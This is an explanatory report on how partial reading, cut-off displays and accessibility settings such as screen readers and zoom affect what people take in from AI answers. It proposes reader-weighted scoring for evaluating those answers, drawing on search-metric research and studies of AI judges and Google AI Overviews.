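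An error's position affected the accuracy of both generative judges and classifiers. GPT-4o, a generative judge, was weakest on errors in the middle of an answer, while a classifier from the company Skywork did best on late ones. The generative judges' accuracy also varied much more with the length of the answer than the classifiers' did. The same false sentence can therefore lower an answer's score by different amounts, depending on where it appears and which model grades it.

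Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, studied a related case, the chain of reasoning that many models write before their final answer. They showed judges both the reasoning and the final answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They then inserted four false statements unrelated to the question, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days, at either the start or the end of the reasoning. The table shows how often each judge accepted the final answer as correct, when 44.8% of the answers actually were.

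| AI judge | Original reasoning | False statements at the start | False statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

Every judge accepted more answers when the false statements came at the end. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two positions was almost 29 points. Llama3-8B showed practically no gap, but it accepted nearly everything, which left little room for one.

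With these figures, Tu and colleagues probably measured how judges react to an odd interruption more than how well they detect falsehoods. The figures do not measure how judges weigh errors in an answer, because the false statements in the reasoning had no bearing on the question and ideally would not have changed the verdict. True but irrelevant statements had a similar effect. With those at the start, GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of the answers, fewer than with the false ones. Even so, the judges reacted more strongly when the interruption came early.

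In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models searched financial documents for errors. They found errors most easily in the final part, then at the beginning, and had the most trouble with the middle. A long financial document differs from a chatbot answer, but the difficulty with the middle matches GPT-4o's result in *Long-form RewardBench* and a broader finding that language models make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long input.

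So no single correction would fit all AI judges. The models in the two tests of judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read more evenly. An evaluator can check this without human readers by placing the same error at different points in a set of answers and comparing the grades. A judge that is worse at catching errors in the middle of an answer has, at the end, roughly the opposite fault from a human rater. It may catch a false last sentence that most people would never reach.

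### The weight already inside a preference score

A worked illustration with invented numbers shows how partial reading gets into a score. Two answers are identical except for a false statement in the last paragraph of one. Every rater who reads that paragraph votes for the correct answer. Raters who stop earlier see no difference and split evenly. If all the raters reach the last paragraph, the correct answer wins every vote. If 60% reach it, the correct answer gets their votes and half of the remaining 40%, or 80% in total. If 20% reach it, the total is 60%. The general rule for this example is:

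**Share of votes for the correct answer = 50% + 50% × share of raters who reach the error**

The correct answer's share of the vote exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to the share of raters who read as far as the error. In effect, the vote already weights an error by how many raters read it, but nobody has measured what share of raters reach each part of an answer. Real votes are messier because raters make mistakes and care about many things at once. PreferRead suggests that fewer raters read towards the end of an answer, but its coverage figures do not show what share of them got there.

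Users probably have a different curve from raters. A rater can stop reading once one answer looks worse, while a user can stop once their question is answered. If the key fact comes first, a user may leave after one sentence while a rater goes on to compare the details. If it comes last, a user who needs it may read to the end, but a rater may already have voted for the other answer. A flat payment, such as the $3 in PreferRead, also rewards raters for finishing quickly. Users face other pressures, and nobody has compared the two groups on the same answers.

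Reward models trained on such votes can learn the raters' weighting along with their preferences. Training a chatbot on those rewards would then do less to make its last paragraph correct than its first, even if its users read both. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the endings to keep them reading. These questions would bring the votes closer to grades of the full text. Without a check like this, an evaluator who takes ordinary preference votes and then discounts late material by the users' reading curve would discount it twice.

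## What screens and notifications leave out

A cut-off display is a screen, notification or spoken reply that presents only part of an answer unless the user asks for more. People who get an answer this way, for example on a phone or a watch, may stop at a point they did not choose, unlike a rater who skips the last paragraph when it is in front of them.

If someone stops reading a complete answer after the first sentence, that is weak evidence that the answer worked, since they may have found what they wanted. Stopping where a preview cuts off isn't evidence of this, because the reader hasn't seen the rest and may not know there is more. The cut can also change the meaning. Suppose an answer says, "The museum opens on Mondays, but only in July and August." A preview that ends after "Mondays" would mislead someone planning to visit in October, but a grader who saw the whole answer would give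 it full marks because it is correct.

When readers choose where to stop, the reading curve usually slopes down. At a cut it drops all at once, to the share of readers who ask for the rest. For any sentence after the cut:

**Reach = share of readers who open the rest × share of those readers who get as far as the sentence**

Suppose 70% of people tap to open an answer and half of those who tap get to its last line. The reach of that line is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The 50% applies only to people who tapped, who are probably more interested in reading than the others, so an evaluator should not reuse it for a screen that shows the whole answer from the start.

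The point where a screen or notification cuts off an answer is easier to find than the point where a reader stops reading. An evaluator can load the answer on a device and note the last visible word, without an eye tracker. But that word changes with the size of the screen, window and text.

### Five kinds of cut-off display

| Display | What appears first | How to get the rest | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
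| Long page | The part above the "fold", the bottom edge of the first screen | Scroll | No rate per answer, but 19% of looking time was below the fold in a test by Allawati and colleagues |
| "Show more" button | The opening of the answer | Click or tap | 88% for AI Overviews in Growth Memo's 2025 study |
| Notification preview | Usually a title and one or a few lines | Expand the notification or open the app | No known figure |
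| Watch face | Usually a title, then a few lines | Keep the wrist raised and scroll | No known figure |
| Spoken reply | Usually a short answer, read aloud | Ask for more or look at a screen | No known figure |

These displays differ in how clearly they signal that part of the answer is missing. A half-visible paragraph or a labelled button gives a strong hint. A spoken reply has no scroll bar, so a listener cannot tell whether the assistant has finished the answer or only its first part. Notifications vary with the owner's settings, and many phones can hide the text until the owner unlocks the screen. Some phones replace the text with an AI-written summary, which a reading curve cannot describe because the summary is not a prefix of the answer.

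The 88% for the button can't safely replace the missing figures because it comes from study participants, while someone glancing at a watch may be crossing a road.

Google has also changed how the button works since that study. In January 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026), clicking "Show more" opened a layer over the search results that people had to close to get back to them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Expandable Drop Downs* (2026) reported that by March, Google seemed to be introducing overviews with drop-down sections. A person can open the third section and leave the first two closed, so a single stopping point no longer describes what they read.

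In August, Google confirmed that some overviews now open in full without a click when its systems determine that this is useful, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026). If someone has started scrolling to the results below, Google cancels the expansion so that they do not lose their place. By November, Google was opening the overviews for all definition searches in full, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*. An evaluator who uses a click rate or a reading curve therefore needs to know which version of the display it came from.

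### Looking above and below the fold

The best evidence on the fold comes from the eye-tracking study that Allawati and colleagues presented at SIGIR 2026, a conference on search technology. They recruited 36 people for the main study, all with university degrees and about three-quarters under 29. In November and December 2025, each person did the same ten search tasks in a lab, in random order. Each task began with a short scenario, such as wanting to know how much the average American gives to charity. The participant then clicked a link that ran a ready-made search and showed a copy of a Google results page, with an AI Overview at the top and ten ordinary results below it. Participants could open the results and had no time limit.

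On average, 44% of the page was visible without scrolling, or "above the fold". Over the ten tasks, the average participant spent 340 seconds looking at text above the fold and 82 seconds looking at text below it. Per unit of area, the part above the fold got about five times as much looking time as the part below.

Each fixation lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts of the page. Participants spent less total time on the lower part because they looked at far fewer spots there.

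Allawati and colleagues also divided the looking time for each item by its number of words. AI Overviews got 170 milliseconds per word, the first ordinary result 99.5, the second 70 and the fourth 47. Later results ranged from 36 to 54, with no steady fall. Careful reading at four words a second takes 250 milliseconds per word, so at least some participants must have skimmed the overview or left part of it unread, although it was at the top of the page.

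Every page in the study had an overview at the top, so the effects of position and content can't be separated. People may have looked at the overview because of where it was, because it summarised the answer, or for both reasons. The comparison across the fold has the same problem. The ordinary results took up 2.7 times the area of the overview, so the overview probably fitted above the fold on most pages, and its appeal would have raised the total for the upper part.

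Allawati and colleagues suspect that interest played a role. They cite a 2010 experiment in which the first ordinary result got the most attention even though advertisements appeared above it. A direct test would show some people the overview at the top and others the same overview further down. The researchers suggest trying other positions in future work.

The type of question also made a difference. When participants had to find a simple fact, they spent an average of 32.9 seconds on the overview and 13.5 on the ordinary results. When they had to understand a topic, the averages were 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, a gap that was not statistically significant. The two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so complexity may not be the only cause.

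The closest thing to a reading curve in this study is the number of participants with looking time recorded for each result. All 36 had some for the first ordinary result, and 25 (69%) had some for the tenth. One look on any of the ten pages was apparently enough to count, so the share who looked at the tenth result on a single page must have been lower than 69% unless the same people looked every time. These figures also come from lists of separate results, and people may move differently through the sentences of one answer.

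### Google's health disclaimer

Allawati and colleagues left out health topics to avoid causing discomfort, but a hidden line in a health answer can matter a great deal. In February 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews on health questions showed a disclaimer only after people clicked "Show more". The disclaimer was below all the added text, in smaller and lighter type.

To read the disclaimer, a person had to click the button, scroll to the end of the longer text and notice a pale line there. In Growth Memo's health search, on artificial sweeteners, the average scroll depth was 52%. Each person who reaches the bottom counts as 100% in that average, so at most 52% of people can have scrolled that far. The true share is probably lower, because people who stopped partway also raised the average. This is only a rough guide to how many people could have seen the disclaimer, because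 it comes from one search in a small study with an error in its headline figures.

Google replied that the text of its summaries often includes advice to seek medical care. This is a reasonable defence in principle, because advice in the opening sentences reaches more people than a disclaimer at the end. Google similarly says in its document on AI Overviews that, for many questions on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where the quality of information is critical, the overviews include advice on when to consult an expert or check the information.

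One audit found such advice much less often than the reply suggests. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of them, and only 11% of the overviews contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to consult a professional. Not every answer needs one, since some of the questions about when something happens or how long it takes carry little risk. Even so, 11% is hard to reconcile with "often", at least for this topic. The audit came out before the Guardian's report, and newer overviews may differ.

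A more recent study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), suggests that the summaries also leave out specific medical caveats. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected overviews for thousands of health questions from HealthBench, a test for medical AI in which physicians write a grading checklist for each question. GPT-4.1 applied the checklists and gave the overviews 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and symptoms that need attention. Moving a general disclaimer to the top would not supply a missing caveat about a particular drug or symptom.

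Agnoli and colleagues graded the full text of each overview, so a caveat earned the same points whether Google showed it at once or behind a button. Their completeness score therefore doesn't cover the Guardian's finding, which is about what Google put on the screen. A person can miss a caveat because the system didn't write it, which calls for a better answer, or because Google didn't show it at once, which calls for a better layout.

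Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, also has a general warning that the overviews "can and will make mistakes". Searchers see it only if they go to that page.

Since August, Google has automatically expanded the overview for some searches, so people don't have to click to see the full answer. If the disclaimer is still at the end of the overview, they can reach it just by scrolling. But Google did not mention the disclaimer in its statement to Search Engine Roundtable about the change. The Guardian documented where the disclaimer was, but it would take an experiment on warning placement to find out how much its position affected what people did.

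### Short answers leave less to cut

Many answers are too short for a phone screen to cut off much of them. The median AI summary in March 2025 was 67 words, probably four or five sentences. That can fit on one phone screen, so reordering the sentences may have little effect on how many people see each one. A notification that shows only two lines would still cut most of the summary.

Pew Research Center had browsing records from 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March. It repeated those searches between April 7 and 17 and collected the text of the 12,593 summaries that appeared. The lengths therefore describe the April summaries, which may differ from the ones people saw in March.

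Health answers can be much longer. The overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected averaged 283 words, about four times Pew's median, which would take about 71 seconds to read at four words a second. Far more of an answer that long is likely to be below the fold or behind a button.

This comparison does not establish that Google's summaries have become four times longer. Pew used ordinary searches, while half of the HealthBench questions had 31 words or more, and some were several sentences or a whole conversation. Such questions are unusual as searches, and Pew found that summaries appeared more often for longer searches, in 8% of those with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. The 283 is also a mean, which very long answers can pull upwards, and the longest overview had 1,983 words.

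An evaluator could start by counting how many answers in a test set extend beyond the first screen on common devices. If few do, correcting for the screen cutoff will hardly change the results, and it is more useful to find out where readers choose to stop.

### Fading the less important words

A developer can also help skimmers without changing the wording or the grade. Grammar-preserving text saliency modulation (GP-TSM) keeps the words that carry the core meaning dark and makes finer details paler. To choose which words to fade, a language model shortens the sentences in steps, keeping them grammatical after each one. Even the palest words remain legible, in case the model has faded something the reader needs.

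An eye-tracking study, *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024), tested this on 24 college students. They read passages from practice papers for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate study, some with fading and some in plain text. The students looked at the darkest words for over 100 milliseconds longer than the lightest ones, and they skipped the light words more often. In plain text, the same groups of words got roughly equal attention. Because the words were identical, the shading very probably caused the difference. The search-page study could not separate the effect of display from that of content.

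Despite the paper's title, the gain in comprehension was not statistically significant. Students answered an average of 0.71 out of two questions correctly with fading and 0.62 without it. However, they rated the faded text as less mentally demanding. The researchers explained the fading beforehand and let students read at their own pace, so hurried users who have never seen it may react differently. Students still tended to look at the beginning and end of a paragraph, even when those parts were faded.

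Full-text grading would score the faded and plain versions the same because their wording is identical. Reader-weighted grading could score the faded version higher if the shading led more skimmers to a key fact near the end. But a curve based only on position would not reflect that gain, so the evaluator would have to measure reading again with the new display.

Emphasis can also mislead. Google highlights a sentence in some AI Overviews and in some featured snippets, which are boxed passages from web pages. Hu and colleagues found that AI Overviews and featured snippets on the same results page were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. The highlighted text was inconsistent in 41% of cases, so people who read only that text would see more contradictions.

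Fading carries a similar risk if the model fades the wrong words. In the museum answer, pale type for "but only in July and August" could mislead a skimmer just as the cut-off preview could. Google's disclaimer was also in lighter type than the text above it. The GP-TSM result comes from a different setting, but it gives reason to expect that some people who reached the disclaimer skipped it.

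## Accessibility settings and reading by ear

People may also enlarge the text, magnify part of the screen or have a computer read the answer aloud. Each setting affects which part of an answer they read or hear first and how much effort it takes to continue.

### Enlarged text and magnifiers

Doubling the letter size halves both the number of characters on a line and the number of lines on a screen, so a screen that held 120 words then holds about 30. The table applies the same arithmetic to the median AI summary, which Pew Research Center measured at 67 words in 2025, and to a longer answer.

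| Letter size | Words on the first screen | Screens for a 67-word answer | Screens for a 300-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 1 | 3 |
| 200% | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| 400% | 7 or 8 | 9 | 40 |

A fact at the fortieth word is on the first screen at normal text size and on the second at 200%. The reader has to scroll further to reach it at the larger size, but this doesn't show whether they will. Someone who always enlarges text is used to scrolling and may read just as far as anyone else.

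An accessibility rule from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, requires that people be able to enlarge a website's text to 200% without losing content or functions. *Understanding SC 1.4.4 Resize Text (Level AA)* defines this as twice the width and height, as in the table. A page may still shorten some labels, such as the subject line of an email, if it signals that there is more and shows the full text on request. W3C warns that above 200%, words may overlap or run out of space, and a line may hold only one word.

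A second rule, explained in W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.10 Reflow (Level AA)*, covers higher zoom and requires ordinary text to rewrap to fit a window 320 CSS pixels wide, so that people can read it by scrolling in one direction. (A CSS pixel is the unit web designers use for size.) A window that is 1,280 CSS pixels wide at normal size is 320 wide at 400% zoom. Tables, maps and code may still need sideways scrolling because their meaning depends on their layout. If a chatbot answers with a wide table, someone at high zoom may miss the last column.

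A page can meet the reflow rule without making its letters four times as large. W3C describes a page that halves its text size in a narrow window, so its letters at 400% zoom are only twice their normal size. It also warns that fixed adverts and menus can cover much of the remaining space. On one laptop at 400% zoom, that space was only 318 by 236 CSS pixels. A chatbot's typing box could do the same if it stays on the screen.

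Both rules protect access to the text, but neither limits how far a person must scroll, so a page that complies can still put the key fact ten screens down.

Unlike browser zoom, a screen magnifier enlarges part of the screen, and the user moves the enlarged area around. If the text does not rewrap, the first view may not be a prefix of the answer. Suppose the 120 words fill twelve lines of ten words each. At 200%, a magnifier placed at the top left shows the first five words of each of the first six lines. Browser zoom with reflow also shows 30 words, but they are the first 30 words of the answer. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, says text is very difficult to read when people have to pan sideways to follow it.

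### How people move through text with a screen reader

A screen reader turns text into synthetic speech or braille. It can read an answer in order from the top, and the user can pause, go back or jump to the next heading, list or link.

WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) gives the latest figures on how people use these commands. The survey received 1,780 valid responses in July and August, mostly from people who are blind. WebAIM asked what they were most likely to do first when looking for information on a long web page:

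- 67.8% go through the headings.
- 12.5% use the search function.
- 9.7% read through the page.
- 6.7% go through the links.
- 3.4% go through landmarks, which are labelled regions such as the main content or the menu.

Only about a tenth of these respondents start a long page the way a reading curve assumes, by reading from the top. Someone who jumps between headings may hear the last heading of an answer before its second sentence. A fact near the end could then reach more listeners if it had its own heading, while an early fact in the middle of a paragraph could reach fewer.

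Advanced users were also more likely than beginners to pick headings as their first choice (72.1% compared with 41.4%), though only 60 respondents called themselves beginners. WebAIM did not control who took part, and the question was about web pages. Many chatbot answers are short or have no headings, so people may listen to them from the top.

Chatbots add a difficulty because text can arrive while the screen reader is speaking. The software may interrupt itself if it announces every new fragment, but if it announces nothing, the user may not know that the answer has arrived. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people learn about charts, describes a chat page designed to avoid these problems. The page has hidden "live regions", whose changes a screen reader announces, so the user hears that the AI is thinking and then hears the reply. Each message has a heading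 that users can jump to, and the page keeps their place when new text appears. The French experiment in which visitors preferred streamed answers is weak evidence about people who hear them through a screen reader.

A cut-off display can also fail without the user knowing. For *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people about online forums and AI tools. One had heard only the positive reviews of a product because the screen reader did not announce the button that opened the negative ones. The share of readers who open the rest of an answer therefore depends on both their interest and whether their software announces the button.

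### What studies of blind chatbot users measured

Four people in those interviews said that AI tools gave long answers even when asked for short steps. One described steps hidden in the middle of a long story: "I can't just skim, so I listen, rewind, listen again." The bad order made this person spend more time on the answer, rather than stop early.

A person can listen to everything and still miss what matters. Another participant said that forum replies sometimes have an important condition in the middle, such as that a fix works only on one version of the software. The condition did not sound like the main point, so the participant could hear it without realising it was a warning.

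Kodandaram and colleagues also cite older research on search engines, in which about 13% of blind users went past the first page of results, compared with 43% of sighted users. But leaving a list of links is different from leaving an answer halfway through, and no known study compares how far blind and sighted people get through the same chatbot answer. An evaluator therefore has no good reason to assume that either group stops sooner.

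The most detailed recent experiment, *Q&A or Document-Based?* (Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), measured what people remembered. The researchers invented two worlds and wrote 25 documents about each, so that nobody could know the material beforehand. Sixteen screen reader users explored one world through linked documents and the other through a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without access to either tool, they described each world and answered a question about a problem in it.

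| Average per participant | Documents | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents visited | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Main topics recalled | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Errors in the description | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Share of recalled items that were wrong | 12% | 26% |

The gap in documents visited depends partly on a rule that counted a chatbot reply as a visit only if it included information from at least five consecutive sentences of a document. The gaps in recall and errors don't depend on this rule. However, the document version also came with raised maps and diagrams that participants could touch, which may have helped them remember.

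Participants were poor judges of which tool had helped them more. Ten of the 16 thought they had learned more with the chatbot, but only five did better with it on the researchers' measure. Nine felt more confident answering the final question after using the chatbot, but none of them did better with it. A preference vote among these participants would have been a poor guide to what they had learned.

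Cipriano and colleagues suggest that the documents required more effort, which may have improved memory, and gave people a ready-made structure. One participant knew how big the "container" of information was when using documents, but several could not tell with the chatbot whether they had heard everything on a topic. The study had no sighted group, so the same thing may happen to people who read by eye.

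*From Struggle to Success* (2026) tested AskEase, an AI assistant that gives screen reader users step-by-step help with computer tasks. Among 12 participants, it improved task success and reduced effort and frustration. AskEase also uses information about what the person is doing, so the study doesn't show how much presenting answers in steps contributed to the improvement.

### The time it takes to hear an answer

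*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. The average for reading aloud was 183. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) tested how fast 1,409 volunteers could follow synthetic speech. The table shows how long a 300-word answer takes at these speeds.

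| Way of taking in the answer | Words per minute | Time for 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Average silent reading | 238 | 76 seconds |
| Average reading aloud | 183 | 98 seconds |
| Normal speech | 120–180 | 100–150 seconds |
| Average fastest speech that volunteers could follow | 298 | 60 seconds |
| Fast setting of some experienced screen reader users | 500 | 36 seconds |

Hearing the answer takes longer than reading it at ordinary speaking speeds, and less than half as long at 500 words a minute. But Bragg and colleagues tested single words and short sentences, which are easier to follow at high speed than a long explanation. For longer listening, *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which comprehension stayed good up to about 275 words a minute. At that speed, this answer takes 65 seconds.

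These times also assume the person takes in every word once. A sighted reader can glance down the page and skip a paragraph, while a listener has to hear enough of it to know it is safe to skip. Screen readers also add words, such as "heading level 2" or "link".

Visual impairment alone was a poor guide to listening speed. The average fastest rate was 301 words a minute for visually impaired volunteers and 297 for sighted ones. Visually impaired people under 45 typically had the highest rates and those over 45 the lowest, so a single listening speed for "blind users" would describe few of them well. Practice probably explains part of this difference, since the people who did best had often started using screen readers young.

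### Text-to-speech and plain language

Some people who can see the text also have it read aloud. W3C says that people with cognitive, language and learning disabilities use text-to-speech software, and WebAIM says that people with dyslexia may benefit from magnification. Neither gives figures on how far these users get through a text. Only 53 respondents to WebAIM's survey reported a cognitive or learning disability, which is too few to provide those figures. Results from blind listeners may not apply to people who look at the page while listening, because they can see how much is left.

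A plain-language setting raises a different problem because it changes the answer's words. A reading curve for the original no longer applies, as with an AI-written notification summary, so an evaluator has to grade the version the person received. No published study seems to have measured whether such settings make people read further into AI answers.

### Why one average curve fails

Studies of reading often exclude the people who use these settings. Allawati and colleagues admitted only people with normal vision, with or without glasses, no eye or cognitive health conditions, and no past eye surgery. These rules help an eye tracker produce consistent data, but a curve from such a study shouldn't be applied to everyone. Webcam gaze and mouse position can't track a blind listener's progress, because neither follows the speech. With the user's permission, a screen reader could log the last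 sentence it spoke. That would show what the person had the chance to hear, but not whether they were listening.

An average score can hide how well an answer works for one group of readers. Suppose 90 people read an answer by eye and 10 use a screen reader to jump between headings. Version A puts the key fact at the end under its own heading, while Version B puts it in the second sentence, without a heading.

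| Share who get the key fact | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people reading by eye | 50% | 80% |
| 10 people jumping by heading | 90% | 40% |
| Average over all 100 | 54% | 76% |
| Worst-served group | 50% | 40% |

Version B does better on average, but version A does better for the worst-served group. The separate figures also give a reason to try a third version, with the fact near the top under its own heading, which might serve both groups.

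An evaluator can report a separate curve for each group, average over the groups, or use the score of the worst-served group. Separate curves give the most information but need the most data. If half of 16 participants reach a sentence, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take almost 400 participants.

Averaging across all users gives a single score, but small groups barely affect it. If 2% of users have a certain setting, failing all of them lowers the answer's score by at most 2 points. Scoring by the worst-served group prevents this, but makes the score depend heavily on the noisiest estimate. A small group can come last by chance, and then a change that helps everyone else doesn't raise the score. The most sensible course is to publish the average alongside the group scores and their margins of error, and to treat a low group score as a reason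 to collect more data.

The groups should be based on how people receive the answer, such as "speech with heading jumps" or "text at 400%", rather than on diagnoses, which overlap. The consultancy Intopia surveyed 218 people in Australia and New Zealand for its *Assistive Technology Survey Results 2025 Fact Sheet* (2026). Nearly half of the respondents with a disability reported two or more conditions. Of all respondents, 80% used both a desktop computer and a phone or tablet, so the same person can belong on different curves at different times of day.

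### The privacy cost of measuring groups

A company that sorts its users by accessibility setting may learn who is disabled. Using a screen reader is a much stronger sign of disability than enlarging text, which people do for many reasons. In WebAIM's survey, 94.8% of respondents used a screen reader because of a disability.

Some people do not want to disclose a visual impairment. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), a study with blind and visually impaired users, one participant said, "Nobody really wants you to know that they cannot see." The objection is old in web design. Web Axe's *Clearing Up Summary*, an accessibility blog post from about 2014, says that a proposal to let websites detect screen readers scared the post's author and many others in the field.

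Other users want the system to have information about their setup. Half of the people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed were frustrated at having to tell the chatbot about their screen reader and computer in every new conversation. But they would be sharing this information to get instructions they could use, which doesn't give a company permission to infer a disability and keep a record of it for research.

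Gaze recordings also pose a privacy risk. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) notes that eye-tracking data counts as biometric and could in principle identify a person, although this would take disproportionate effort.

An evaluator can avoid much of this privacy risk. Checking what fits on the first screen at 200% or 400% magnification requires a test device but no user data. To study how people read, a company can pay volunteers who agree to share their settings, and publish results only for groups large enough that nobody can be identified.

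## Turning reading data into a score

An evaluator with a measured or assumed reading curve can multiply each fact's importance by the share of readers who reach it, then add up the results. Search-engine evaluation often weights results by position too, but the sentences in an answer depend on each other more than the links in a list do, because a later sentence can change what an earlier one means.

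### The formula and an example

The evaluator first divides the answer into passages, each a sentence or short paragraph that makes one point. Passage *i* gets a value, *v(i)*, for how much it helps the person who asked. *S(i)* is the share of readers who reach that passage and read it. For an answer with *n* passages, the two scores are:

**Full-text score = v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)**

**Reader-weighted score = v(1)S(1) + v(2)S(2) + … + v(n)S(n)**

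If everyone finishes the answer, every S(i) is 1 and the scores are equal.

The values can come from nugget labels or checklist weights. Wanner and colleagues also describe an older method that combines the ratings of several assessors, which gives finer grades than "vital" and "okay". *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights the facts an answer should contain by importance, so leaving out an important one lowers the score more.

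A fact should earn credit only in the first passage that states it. For example, Pradeep and colleagues print an answer about African rulers that opens by stating that the rulers captured and supplied slaves. The closing summary repeats this, but anyone who reads that far already has the fact.

The point values and reading curve in this example are invented. Someone asks how to remove bathroom mould with bleach. A good answer covers the method (4 points), ventilation (2), drying the surface (1), preventing new mould (1) and a warning against mixing bleach with other cleaners (2). Three answers contain the same five passages in different orders.

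| Position | Share who read it | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Method, 4.0 | Prevention, 1.0 | Warning, 2.0 |
| 2 | 80% | Ventilation, 1.6 | Drying, 0.8 | Method, 3.2 |
| 3 | 60% | Drying, 0.6 | Ventilation, 1.2 | Ventilation, 1.2 |
| 4 | 40% | Prevention, 0.4 | Warning, 0.8 | Drying, 0.4 |
| 5 | 30% | Warning, 0.6 | Method, 1.2 | Prevention, 0.3 |
| **Reader-weighted score** | | **7.2** | **5.0** | **7.1** |
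| **Full-text score** | | **10** | **10** | **10** |

Answer B scores low because only 30% of readers reach the method, which is the main thing they asked for. A and C score almost the same. These scores measure helpfulness, so they leave out the unwarned share, which is the proportion of readers who see the method but not the warning.

### The same score, counted by reader

The calculation above works passage by passage. An evaluator can also grade the prefix that each reader read and average the grades. The share of readers who stop after a passage is the drop in the curve between that passage and the next. In the example, the curve falls from 100% to 80% after the first passage, so 20% of readers stop there. The 30% who reach the last passage all finish the answer.

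| Stops after passage | Share of readers | Points gained from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 20% | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 10% | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 30% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | | **7.2** | **5.0** | **7.1** |

The averages match the earlier scores. Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, proved that this always happens when values simply add. A passage contributes its value once for every reader who stops there or further down, and S(i) is the share of such readers, so adding by passage gives the same result as adding by reader.

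Counting by reader also shows which comparisons depend on the curve. Answer A gives at least as many points as B at every stopping point, so if people read from the top, A can never score lower than B, whatever the curve. Whether A scores higher than C does depend on the curve, because people who stop after the first passage get 2 more points from A, while those who stop after the third or fourth get 1 more point from C.

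S(i) is easy to confuse with the share of readers who stop at passage *i*. Using the stopping shares as weights in the formula would give A only 2.1 points, which is the average value of the last passage each person read and ignores everything they read before it. Carterette treats measures of this kind as a separate family.

Adding up the values is only one way to combine them. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (Chen and Sakai, 2023) compares several, including taking the sum or average over the items a searcher has seen, and counting only the best or last item. Counting only the best might suit a question with one short answer, such as the number of planets, because someone who has read "eight" may not care about the rest. If only the best passage counted in the mould example, A would score 4.0, C 3.6 and B 2.2.

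Chen and Sakai tested these options on two collections of search results, with 80 and 43 topics. Scores based on the best item were usually worse at ranking systems consistently across topics and at detecting statistically significant differences between systems. The most reliable option was the expected rate of gain, which is the expected sum divided by the number of items a person is expected to view. With a fixed curve, that number is the same for every answer, so the rate and the sum produce the same ranking. Chen and Sakai note that a stable measure does not necessarily measure what users care about.

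### The older discount from search

The best-known position discount is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2017), in *IR evaluation methods for retrieving highly relevant documents*, a reprint of their 2000 paper, argued that a document further down a list is worth less because the user is less likely to examine it. They divided each document's value by the logarithm of its rank, starting at the second rank. With base 2, a document at rank 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value. They rejected dividing by the rank itself as too steep and suggested changing the base of the logarithm to model more or less patient users.

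A common version today divides by the base-2 logarithm of the rank plus one, which makes the first five weights 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Carterette showed that these weights fit a model in which a person picks a stopping point and benefits from everything above it, so they work as a reading curve. The curve drops quickly at first and then flattens. In this model, about 63% of people who view the first item go on to the second, and 86% of those who view the third go on to the fourth.

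Rank-biased precision, another search measure, assumes that the chance of continuing is the same after every item. If that chance is 80%, the shares of readers who reach the first five items are 100%, 80%, 64%, 51% and 41%. Carterette notes that this model appears to fit click records better than DCG does, although DCG remained more popular. Both measures describe people choosing from a list of search results, so an evaluator who applies either one to chatbot answers is assuming that people read those answers in a similar way.

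Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, set out the assumptions under which DCG predicts the results of a live test without bias. The two that matter most for AI answers are that the chance of viewing an item depends only on its position, and that the value of one item doesn't depend on the others. The second is more plausible in the feed they studied, where each item fills most of a phone screen, than in an answer, where one sentence often explains or qualifies another.

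### When a later sentence changes an earlier one

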